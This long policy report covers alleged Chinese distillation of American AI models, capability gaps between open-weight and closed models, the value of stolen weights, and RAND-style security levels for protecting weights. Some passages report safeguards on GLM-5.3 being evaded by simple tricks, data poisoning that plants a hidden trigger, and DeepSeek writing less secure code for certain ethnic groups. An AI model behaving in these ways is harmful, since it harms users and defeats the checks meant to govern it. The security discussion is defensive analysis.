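Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later Kratsios wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). He also accused the company of building a covert platform for large-scale distillation and acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand (Quartz, 2026).

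*White House accuses Moonshot K3 of distilling Anthropic Fable* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable only in June, which left Moonshot less than seven weeks to use its answers. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, those answers could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training. Moonshot could have used answers from older American models earlier in training.

On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A, that named six Chinese companies. The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. The table below combines Anthropic's figures with details of the advisory from CyberScoop, SecureWorld's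 *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported in February | What the agencies alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Copied Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models from late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Copied 18 American models from mid-2025, including Fable 5 for Kimi K3 |
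| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Copied Claude and Gemini models for its M2 model |
| Alibaba | No figure | Copied Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
| StepFun | No figure | Copied Claude and GPT-5 models in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | No figure | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies also said that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for the cost of training its V3 model was misleading because it left out the cost of data that DeepSeek got through distillation. Many people had taken the figure as proof that a frontier model could be cheap.

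They may be right, but most of the American models that SecureWorld lists as DeepSeek's targets are too recent to support the point. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 the following month. Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out later, so DeepSeek could have used them only for updated versions. Of the listed models, only some of the GPT-4 family came out early enough to be used for the original V3.

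SecureWorld also found no direct evidence in the advisory that Beijing had directed the campaigns. The agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is an inference and a weaker claim than state sponsorship. The advisory is not wholly independent of Anthropic's disclosure, since it repeats the detail that MiniMax changed its target within 24 hours.

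### China's reply and a paper trail

China's commerce ministry responded to the July charge by denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models. It also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the introduction to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Both statements can be true, because a company can distil its own models or open-weight ones. After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", and the ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears".

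Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property. They made no firm commitments, a US official told Reuters for its investigation, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026).

For that investigation, published in November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements, company disclosures and government documents. Alibaba researchers had described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide a programming task and then trained a smaller model to do the planning. Reuters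 also found companies developing software to automate the process and hiring specialists to prepare the material.

These documents make a blanket denial hard to believe, since Chinese researchers described the practice under their own names. They are weaker evidence about the companies' best models, because the papers that Reuters describes mostly concern small student models and older American teacher models, and people with the most to hide probably don't publish their methods. Reuters found that government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through Chinese industry, but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

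### Is distillation the main reason Chinese models caught up?

A US official told Reuters that Washington believes distillation is the main factor in Chinese developers' progress. Two people familiar with the developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Distillation cannot explain every kind of progress, because a model's answers contain almost no information about its internal design. A company that finds a way to run its model on fewer chips must have got the idea elsewhere, perhaps from its own research, published work, a new employee or theft. DeepSeek's more efficient attention mechanism, which other Chinese laboratories have adopted, is an advance of this kind. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, credits Chinese laboratories with advances in model design and training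 "that are now industry standards". These advances were probably not copied from American companies, which would have little reason to adopt copies of their own methods.

Distillation better explains skills in reasoning, programming and using software tools. Anthropic and the agencies say the companies were after these skills, which post-training does a lot to shape. The same skills count for a lot in published comparisons between models, so copying could narrow the gap in those comparisons more than the gap in underlying ability.

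The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company gained. Huang and colleagues changed a large model's behaviour with 10,750 examples, far fewer than DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges or MiniMax's 13 million. Copied skills can also spread between Chinese laboratories through open-weight models, so a company may benefit from American models' answers without querying those models itself.

Engineers could measure the effect of distillation by training the same model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without, but only the Chinese companies could do this for their best models. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not yet show how important distillation is to any particular laboratory. Distillation has probably saved Chinese companies time and money in post-training, but no public evidence justifies ranking it above their own engineering.

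### Contracts, courts and sanctions

The most direct legal protection is the contract with the customer. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. A developer that catches a customer doing this can close the account, but Anthropic reports that a new account soon replaces each one it bans. To sue, the developer would have to identify the company behind a reseller and then persuade a court, probably in China, to act against it.

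The lawyer Sarah Tishler has pointed out that no court has settled whether breaking such a contract counts as an improper way of getting information under trade secret law. A developer would also have to say what the secret was. Because it sells its model's answers to anyone with an account, it would have a better case over what it deliberately hides, such as the model's reasoning steps. American developers are also awkward plaintiffs because, as CyberScoop notes, authors, artists and media organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

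On 22 April 2026, the foreign affairs committee of the House of Representatives approved a bill aimed at this practice, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which then still needed approval from the full House, the Senate and the president. It would give the government 180 days to identify the foreign companies that extract abilities from American models and the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts. The government would publish a list of offenders and report to Congress every year for three years. Officials would then vote on whether to add the offenders to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their property in the United States.

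The bill permits the president to freeze property but does not require it. Just Security defends this discretion as a bargaining tool, because a company that proved it had stopped copying might avoid punishment. But a government may never use an optional penalty, particularly during trade talks.

The administration can act without the bill. In July Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List "will be on the table" when distillation amounts to theft. Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open AI development, and the administration has tried to target fraud and large-scale copying without restricting the technique itself.

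Sanctions would also burden American firms. Cloud providers would have to screen their customers more carefully, and firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models could face legal trouble over licences and payments. Sanctions would not recall models that people have already downloaded, and other Chinese laboratories could keep learning from them.

### Spotting a copier

Developers can try to stop the copying themselves. Anthropic gives the example of a request for a careful, well-reasoned data analysis, which looks harmless on its own but suspicious when hundreds of linked accounts send tens of thousands of versions of it. Anthropic uses software to look for such patterns, has tightened identity checks for the types of account that copiers most often exploit, and is working on ways to make its answers less useful for training.

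The three agencies recommend that developers secretly give suspected copiers worse answers, for example with shallower reasoning. A copier who knew about the change could go elsewhere. But a developer may mistake an honest customer who uses the model heavily for a copier, and that customer would have no way to find out why their answers got worse. SecureWorld notes that businesses may now wonder whether this is already happening to them.

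Companies could catch more copying if they shared information, since a campaign spread over several providers may look normal to each of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, has begun to do this. According to Just Security, the companies' lawyers worry that sharing information with competitors could break antitrust law. Just Security recommends that the government declare narrow exchanges about security lawful, as it did for cybersecurity in 2014.

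Even good cooperation would mainly catch large campaigns. About 5,000 answers were enough for the Shanghai experiment, and a busy corporate customer could ask for that many in an ordinary week.

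## How much of a national lead can a leak erase?

The damage a leak can do depends first on how far apart the two sides' models are. Researchers usually measure this capability gap in months, counting back to when a leading model first reached the trailing model's score on a set of standard tests, called benchmarks. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap as of 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 had since raised the record to 368.

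### Three months or eight?

The gap depends on the day it is measured. It was 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to Kimi. At that time, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi above three of the leading closed models and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

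Other teams have made similar calculations with other tests. The research group Epoch AI uses its own broad index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch analyst Barry, covers only hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in five fields. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared hacking abilities in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and again in December, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

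| Source | Trailing model | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| CAISI, on a June 2026 model | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, on the same model | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
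| Barry, October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 5 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI, which committed to its own list of benchmarks before seeing any results, found a gap of eight months. V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, where both models now get almost everything right. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

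CAISI combines the tests with a method that examiners use to compare students. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. By CAISI's figures, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro would solve half the time. An eight-month lead therefore makes a large difference on hard tasks but very little on easy ones.

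*How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, sometimes without meaning to, because its questions end up in their data. Private tests are a better guide to how a model will handle a new problem, so the smaller estimates probably understate the gap.

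Researchers also disagree about the trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had narrowed. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the estimate of the general gap rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In Raschka's figures, which go back to 2024, leading open-weight models were mostly between two and six months behind at launch.

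Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open-weight models lag the best closed models by about 4.4 months. It uses data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. That lag means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If a closed model can manage twelve hours of work, the best open-weight model of the same date can manage about seven.

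### A test of Kimi K3's hacking

A lead expressed as a single number of months can hide a sharp difference in one skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the British and American institutes' July 2026 tests of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. One test gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser, and asked it to turn each flaw into a working attack. With credit for partial progress, K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. But K3 never reached the last and most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The most capable closed models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

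The other test was a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times.

The testers switched off the outer safeguards of the American models, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results. The simulated network also had no defenders, and its builders had deliberately left a way through. The comparison is still useful for judging leaks. An intelligence agency that already had K3 would have gained a lot from stealing one of the American models that July, because K3 could not finish the kind of attack the agency would want.

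### Open-weight models are not the same as Chinese models

Most of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, but people often read them as comparing China with the United States. The two comparisons currently give similar results because the best Chinese models are mostly open-weight and the best American ones are mostly closed. If Moonshot kept its next model closed, the open-weight gap would widen even though China had fallen no further behind. The gap would narrow without any Chinese progress if an American company released the world's best open-weight model. Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December, but Raschka estimated that it was 177 days behind the closed leaders, about three months further behind than Kimi.

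CAISI compares the two countries directly, but only through models that their companies have released. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose an American company waits three months to release a finished model, and a Chinese company waits one. If the measured gap were four months, the real gap would be six. If the Chinese company waited longer than the American one, the measured gap would be too large. Nobody outside the companies knows these delays well enough to correct for them.

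A thief inside a laboratory could gain more than the gap between publicly released models suggests, because the thief can take a model that customers have not yet seen. A company that distils a model through its public service can copy only what is already on sale.

### A worked example

The following example is an illustration with round numbers, not a forecast. Suppose that the leading developers' compute grows fourfold each year, and that better algorithms make the same compute go three times as far. Multiplied together, these give "effective compute", which grows twelvefold a year. A rival is six months behind in both chips and algorithms, and one day it learns every algorithm it is missing. Half a year of algorithmic progress is a factor of:

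$$3^{0.5} \approx 1.7$$

To turn this into time, divide its logarithm by the logarithm of a full year's progress:

$$12 \times \frac{\ln 1.73}{\ln 12} \approx 2.7 \text{ months}$$

The rival would still be 3.3 months behind because it would still have fewer chips.

Current growth rates change the answer a little. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This figure covers chips worldwide, so it is only a proxy for what one developer uses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress halves the required compute every eight months, which is equivalent to a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. At these rates the missing algorithms are still worth a factor of 1.7, but that now equals 3.2 months. When compute grows more slowly, algorithms account for more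 of the lead, so stealing them can erase more of it.

The gain may not last. The next table uses the round numbers and leaves out the time it takes to train a model with the stolen methods.

| What the rival steals | Months behind just afterwards | Months behind half a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| All missing algorithms, without improving on them | 3.3 | 6 |
| All missing algorithms, and then improves them as fast as the leader does | 3.3 | 3.3 |
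| The weights of the leader's best model | 0 | 6 |

A rival that normally picks up new methods six months late, from papers and new staff, would have learned the stolen methods within six months anyway. It keeps its gain only if its own researchers can build on what it stole, or if it has a spy who keeps sending more. Stolen weights close the whole gap at once, but the gap reopens as the leader trains better models. After six months, the rival's own models are as good as the one it stole. To stay level with the leader, it must train successors to the stolen model or steal again. What it did with the stolen model in the meantime, such as breaking into foreign networks, could still have lasting effects.

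The assumption that the rival is equally far behind in chips and algorithms does not fit China well. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. At current growth rates, a sevenfold gap in compute amounts to more than two years of growth, yet Chinese models trail American ones by less than a year. Part of the reason may be that a developer needs only a small share of its country's chips to train one good model. Chinese laboratories may also use their chips more efficiently than American laboratories do, in which case they have fewer algorithms left to steal.

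### Is the lead worth protecting?

The argument that leaks endanger a national advantage has four premises:

1. The lead is valuable.
2. It depends on secrets.
3. The rival can use those secrets.
4. The rival would not soon have found them anyway.

The clearest evidence that a short lead can be valuable comes from hacking. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws by itself, and gave it only to trusted defenders. Those defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Five months after the announcement, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which could also build complete attacks. In the researchers' simulated tests, simple tricks got around its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for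 Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but GLM-5.3 is also the strongest open-weight model for hacking in Barry's figures. If someone had leaked the weights of Mythos Preview in its first week, the defenders would have lost most of those five months.

It is less clear that having the best model makes a country powerful in general. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in a frontier model turns into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances should matter less. A country that uses a slightly worse model throughout its factories and army may gain more than one that has the best model but uses it little.

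Lohn argues that American companies want the most capable system at any cost, while China wants wide use and offers free models that are good enough for many purposes. AISI's cost figures support his point about China. One attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Lohn adds that even major American companies use Chinese models, because they can run them on their own servers. If he is right, a theft that moved China three months closer to the frontier would matter less than it seems.

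But the two races overlap more than they did when Lohn testified in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat several leading American models in October, and Moonshot charged the same for it as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol. A company that only wanted reach would probably have charged less. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes a market with room for both open-weight models, which make a task very cheap once they can do it, and the best closed models, which keep making more valuable tasks possible. The lead therefore has some commercial value, but its value for any given task lasts only until a cheaper model can do the same work.

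### Does the lead depend on secrets?

A leak cannot transfer chips, money or customers, which make up a good part of any lead. In the worked example, compute accounts for about half of the gap. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recall the argument, from a Google memo leaked in 2023, that AI laboratories have "no moat", meaning that nothing fundamental stops one from overtaking another. If that is true, secrets give only a temporary advantage.

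Amazon's experience, however, suggests that chips and money are not enough. It is an American company with a huge cloud business, yet its best open-weight model, Ergo, was further behind than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. One possible reason is that Anthropic and OpenAI keep their know-how to themselves. But Amazon may not have tried as hard. According to Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, it closed its advanced AI laboratory in July, and Ergo is a much smaller model than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The comparison does at least show that the American lead belongs to a few companies, which keep their secrets from most of the American industry as well as from China.

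### Can the rival use what it takes?

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai could make much better use of stolen secrets than Ding could. A laboratory that is only months behind already has engineers who can read another lab's training code and see what is new in it. A shortage of chips limits these companies more than a lack of know-how does, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of frontier training grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

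Lohn describes distrust as another obstacle. The Chinese government worries that a foreign model reflects its designer's views, or that its developers could trigger hidden behaviour in it. This fear is reasonable. Lohn cites American research in which 250 planted documents were enough to put such a trigger into a model, and a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uyghurs. A ministry might therefore refuse to run its offices on a stolen American model. Distrust would hinder an intelligence agency looking for flaws in foreign software much less, because it could run the model on isolated machines and check the results.

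### Would the rival have found it anyway?

A secret is worth only the time it saves, which may be just weeks if another laboratory discovers the method independently. There seems to be little direct measurement of how often this happens, so the best evidence is how quickly abilities spread. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was already too late to keep strong hacking tools in friendly hands. The July test of Kimi K3 suggests he was a few months early. By September, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks. By December, AISI had found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well in three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June.

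None of this proves that Z.ai and Moonshot made their discoveries independently. American agencies accuse both companies of distilling American models, and nobody knows how much any distillation narrowed the gap. Neither could have bought answers from Mythos Preview, though, because Anthropic never sold it to the public. The announcement of Mythos Preview may still have helped them by showing every laboratory that such a model was possible.

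Knowledge of what doesn't work is harder to rediscover than a successful method, because laboratories seldom publish their failed experiments. A stolen log of those failures may save a thief more work than the successful method would, because the method is visible in the laboratory's next product or paper.

These objections apply more to leaks in general than to the leak of an unreleased model that is good at hacking. A leak of ordinary algorithms probably shortens the United States' lead by a few months, and the country would have to keep renewing that lead anyway. Leaking the hacking model would be more serious, because defenders need those months to repair their software.

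### If AI systems do the research

All of this would change if AI systems took over most of the work of improving AI. Lohn says American companies hope for a system that can improve itself and so give its owner a runaway advantage. In September, Anthropic's head, Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. In November, he set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one.

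When progress is faster, each month of lead gives a larger advantage. Suppose automated research raised the growth in algorithmic efficiency from 2.8 to 10 times a year, while compute still grew 2.5 times a year. A six-month lead would then give the leader five times the rival's effective compute, up from 2.7 times. Better algorithms would account for 4.3 of those six months, so a larger share of the lead could be stolen.

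A leader would also find it harder to stay ahead of a thief if the stolen model could do AI research. Today a thief needs skilled researchers to build a successor to the model it took, but a model that can do AI research would supply many of them. A thief with only a seventh of the leader's chips could run roughly a seventh as many copies, so it might fall behind again, but it would start from a much better position. However, rivals with their own automated researchers would rediscover secrets sooner, so a leak would save them less time. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

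Theft would especially hurt a developer that wanted to slow down, as Amodei proposes. A company six months ahead can spend up to six months on extra safety work without falling behind its rival. If the rival steals the weights, the company no longer has that time.

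## How well can AI developers protect their models and secrets?

AI developers can probably keep out ordinary hackers, but no public evidence shows that any of them could stop a major government determined to steal a model. Security engineers know most of the defences that might work, but these are expensive, slow to build and awkward for researchers. They also protect model weights much better than ideas, because the weights are a huge file, while an idea can be passed on in a conversation.

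### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of security

Much of the discussion uses a scale from RAND (2024), whose report *Securing AI Model Weights* drew on interviews with 32 experts. The scale sorts attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and describes the level of security that would probably stop each class. The table gives the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse in their later report, and some of the measures that each level adds to the one before.

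| Level | Attack it should stop | Attacker's resources | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempt | One person, several days, $1,000 | Two-step login, access logs, prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops, testing by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal gang or dishonest employee | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | A few central copies of the weights, two-person approval, staff screening |
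| SL4 | Standard operation by a leading intelligence agency | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Separate storage with a hardware limit on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable governments | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, protection fit for top-secret intelligence |

RAND groups dishonest employees with criminal gangs because stopping either takes a similar investment. The employees have far less money than the gangs but start with access to the company's systems.

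The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting out-of-date software, bribing staff, placing a spy among job applicants and seizing a data centre by force. Some are cheap. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer costs $180. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent software could still lose its weights to a bribed technician. The higher security levels therefore require several independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

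For rivalry between countries, the most important step is from SL3 to SL4, because at SL4 the attackers are governments. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, so a leading AI developer should expect to be the target of one. These powers can carry out only a handful of the largest operations.

These levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a major government's top-priority operation. RAND also assumes that the thief is a foreign government working in secret. A developer whose own government is willing to hack or raid companies would find it much harder to protect its models.

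### Is SL5 possible?

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It did not believe off-the-shelf products could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Two proposals from 2026 are more optimistic, largely because the systems they propose have little or no internet connection.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from leading laboratories, has written a preliminary draft called *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It describes a network with no outside connections on which a company would develop, train and use its most sensitive models. Sealed-off parts of this network, called weight enclaves, would hold the weights and run only code that staff had tested and approved. The rooms would normally have no windows or wireless devices, and shielding would block the faint radio signals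 that computers give off. The group has in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose best model might be worth more for use inside the company than as a product. The group wants laboratories to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

The other proposal, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), is narrower and covers only running models that have already been trained. Devices called data diodes would let data through in one direction only, and engineers would prove mathematically that critical components behave as intended. RAND concludes that companies could build such centres now with proven technology. But the software would be fixed, connections would be limited and few people could go inside, so RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The next steps are detailed design and prototypes,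 so no one has yet tested RAND's conclusion in a working building.

The two RAND conclusions are compatible because the 2024 one applied to companies that sell online access to a model while they keep improving it. If both are right, a government could run a finished model under SL5 security years before a laboratory could train one at that level.

Official standards are less advanced. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the think tank IAPS consulted 21 experts, found no security standard written specifically for AI data centres. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to address this. Its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), published in July, describes threats and weaknesses and makes basic recommendations. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the draft carries out a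 request in the White House's AI Action Plan. The agenda for a workshop NIST held that month (NIST, 2026) lists talks on the Task Force's SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3.

### Fewer copies of the weights

IAPS calls model weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers or read them out over the phone. Several defences take advantage of this.

The simplest measure is to keep fewer copies of the weights, since a thief can choose the least protected one. At SL3, researchers cannot copy the weights for their own convenience, and each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Researchers use the model through software that takes inputs and returns outputs without letting them read the weights file. Such software is easy to get wrong. For example, a program that reveals any one weight on request will reveal all of them to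 someone who asks enough times.

RAND suggests letting no more than 20 people copy the weights, 50 work directly with them in an isolated room, and 100 run their own code under a limit on its output. Some of its experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless access was cut to a few dozen people at most. Others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

### How long would a theft take?

A developer can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. If the file has size $S$ and data can leave at rate $r$, stealing it takes at least:

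$$t = \frac{S}{r}$$

RAND gives the example of a server that can send out 400 kilobytes an hour. For a file of one terabyte, or a trillion bytes, that gives:

$$t = \frac{10^{12}}{4\times10^{5}} = 2.5 \text{ million hours} \approx 285 \text{ years}$$

Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second, the same theft would take about 13 minutes.

But a thief may not need the whole file. Models often still work well with only 4 bits per weight, a quarter of the common 16. Many models also divide their work among parts called experts, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. Together, these reductions would shrink the file from a terabyte to 62.5 gigabytes. The table applies several of RAND's suggested limits to both sizes.

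| Limit on outgoing data | Whole file (1 terabyte) | Reduced copy (62.5 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 kilobytes an hour from one server | 285 years | 18 years |
| 1 gigabyte a month for one researcher | 83 years | 5 years |
| 1 gigabyte a month for each of 50 researchers | 20 months | 5 weeks |
| 5 percent of the file's size a year in total (SL4) | 20 years | 15 months |

The third row shows a problem with RAND's example for SL3, which suggests keeping the total outflow below 1 percent of the weights a year. If 50 researchers used their full quotas, they would take out 60 percent. A hacker who controlled all 50 accounts could get the reduced copy in about five weeks. A limit on each person is therefore not enough without a limit on the total. At SL4, the total limit is also built into the hardware, for instance through low-capacity cables, so an intruder who takes over the software cannot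 remove the limit.

Such a tight limit is hard to apply to a public service. Five percent of a terabyte per year is 50 gigabytes, or roughly 12 billion tokens of plain text, which a popular chatbot could send its users in a day. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this defence. Some considered it extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought it ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

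Thiergart and colleagues propose reducing the data that leaves the enclave by removing a model's hidden reasoning from its answers and summarising results first. They would send larger amounts of data on encrypted drives. They concede that the approach could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, because the sites would have to exchange huge amounts of data. It also works only if dangerous models stay much larger than the outputs people need from them.

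### Keeping the weights encrypted while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights in storage and in transit. But a chip has to decrypt them to run the model, and anyone who controls the computer then may be able to copy them. Confidential computing moves this step into a protected area of the chip. The chip stores a key that the rest of the computer cannot read. Before it receives the weights, it proves its identity and shows which software it is running. It then decrypts the weights inside the protected area, runs only approved code and releases only the model's answer.

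RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this technique, although it was not ready for large-scale use in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for some of their protection, and chipmakers' commercial guarantees exclude attacks by someone who can physically tamper with the hardware. An attacker might also extract data by combining several individually permitted operations. Chipmakers take years to develop new security features, so laboratories that want them by 2029 would have to request them now.

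### Checking people and suppliers

Two-person approval stops one employee, or a hacker with one employee's password, from acting alone. The company can split a cryptographic key so that neither person can unlock the weights without the other. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the most sensitive code take effect, because a hacker who controlled two employees' computers could otherwise propose and approve a change overnight. These measures would have done little to stop Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who copied documents from inside the company.

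At SL3, companies run background checks on all staff and screen those with access to the weights every six months. They also train people to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that, in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, colleagues or others had noticed something wrong before the arrest. The Task Force's draft has five tiers of vetting, and the top two include interviews with the candidate and their references. Even people in the top tier would not be allowed to be alone in a protected room. Thiergart and colleagues call this the best approximation of a government clearance that a private company can manage, but they do not know whether it is enough.

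Attackers can also get in through suppliers. Someone who alters a chip at the factory can install a back door that gets around every later defence, so under the draft, companies would inspect important hardware with X-rays and electrical tests. They would also send traffic between sites through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in case one has a flaw.

Training data comes from suppliers too, and an attacker can hide material in it that corrupts the model. The draft proposes keeping all outside data in a separate area until it has passed automated screening, with people reviewing anything suspicious. But the draft acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably detect material hidden by a skilled attacker.

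### Where developers say they stand

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve, and most of their measures are voluntary. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's security levels directly and recommends higher ones for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

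In May 2025, Anthropic said it had tightened security for the launch of Claude Opus 4 with more than 100 measures, including two-person approval and preliminary limits on outgoing data. The measures mainly targeted non-state attackers and did not cover state-backed hackers or sophisticated insiders. Under RAND's security levels, this protection fell short of SL4, and its protection against insiders also fell short of SL3.

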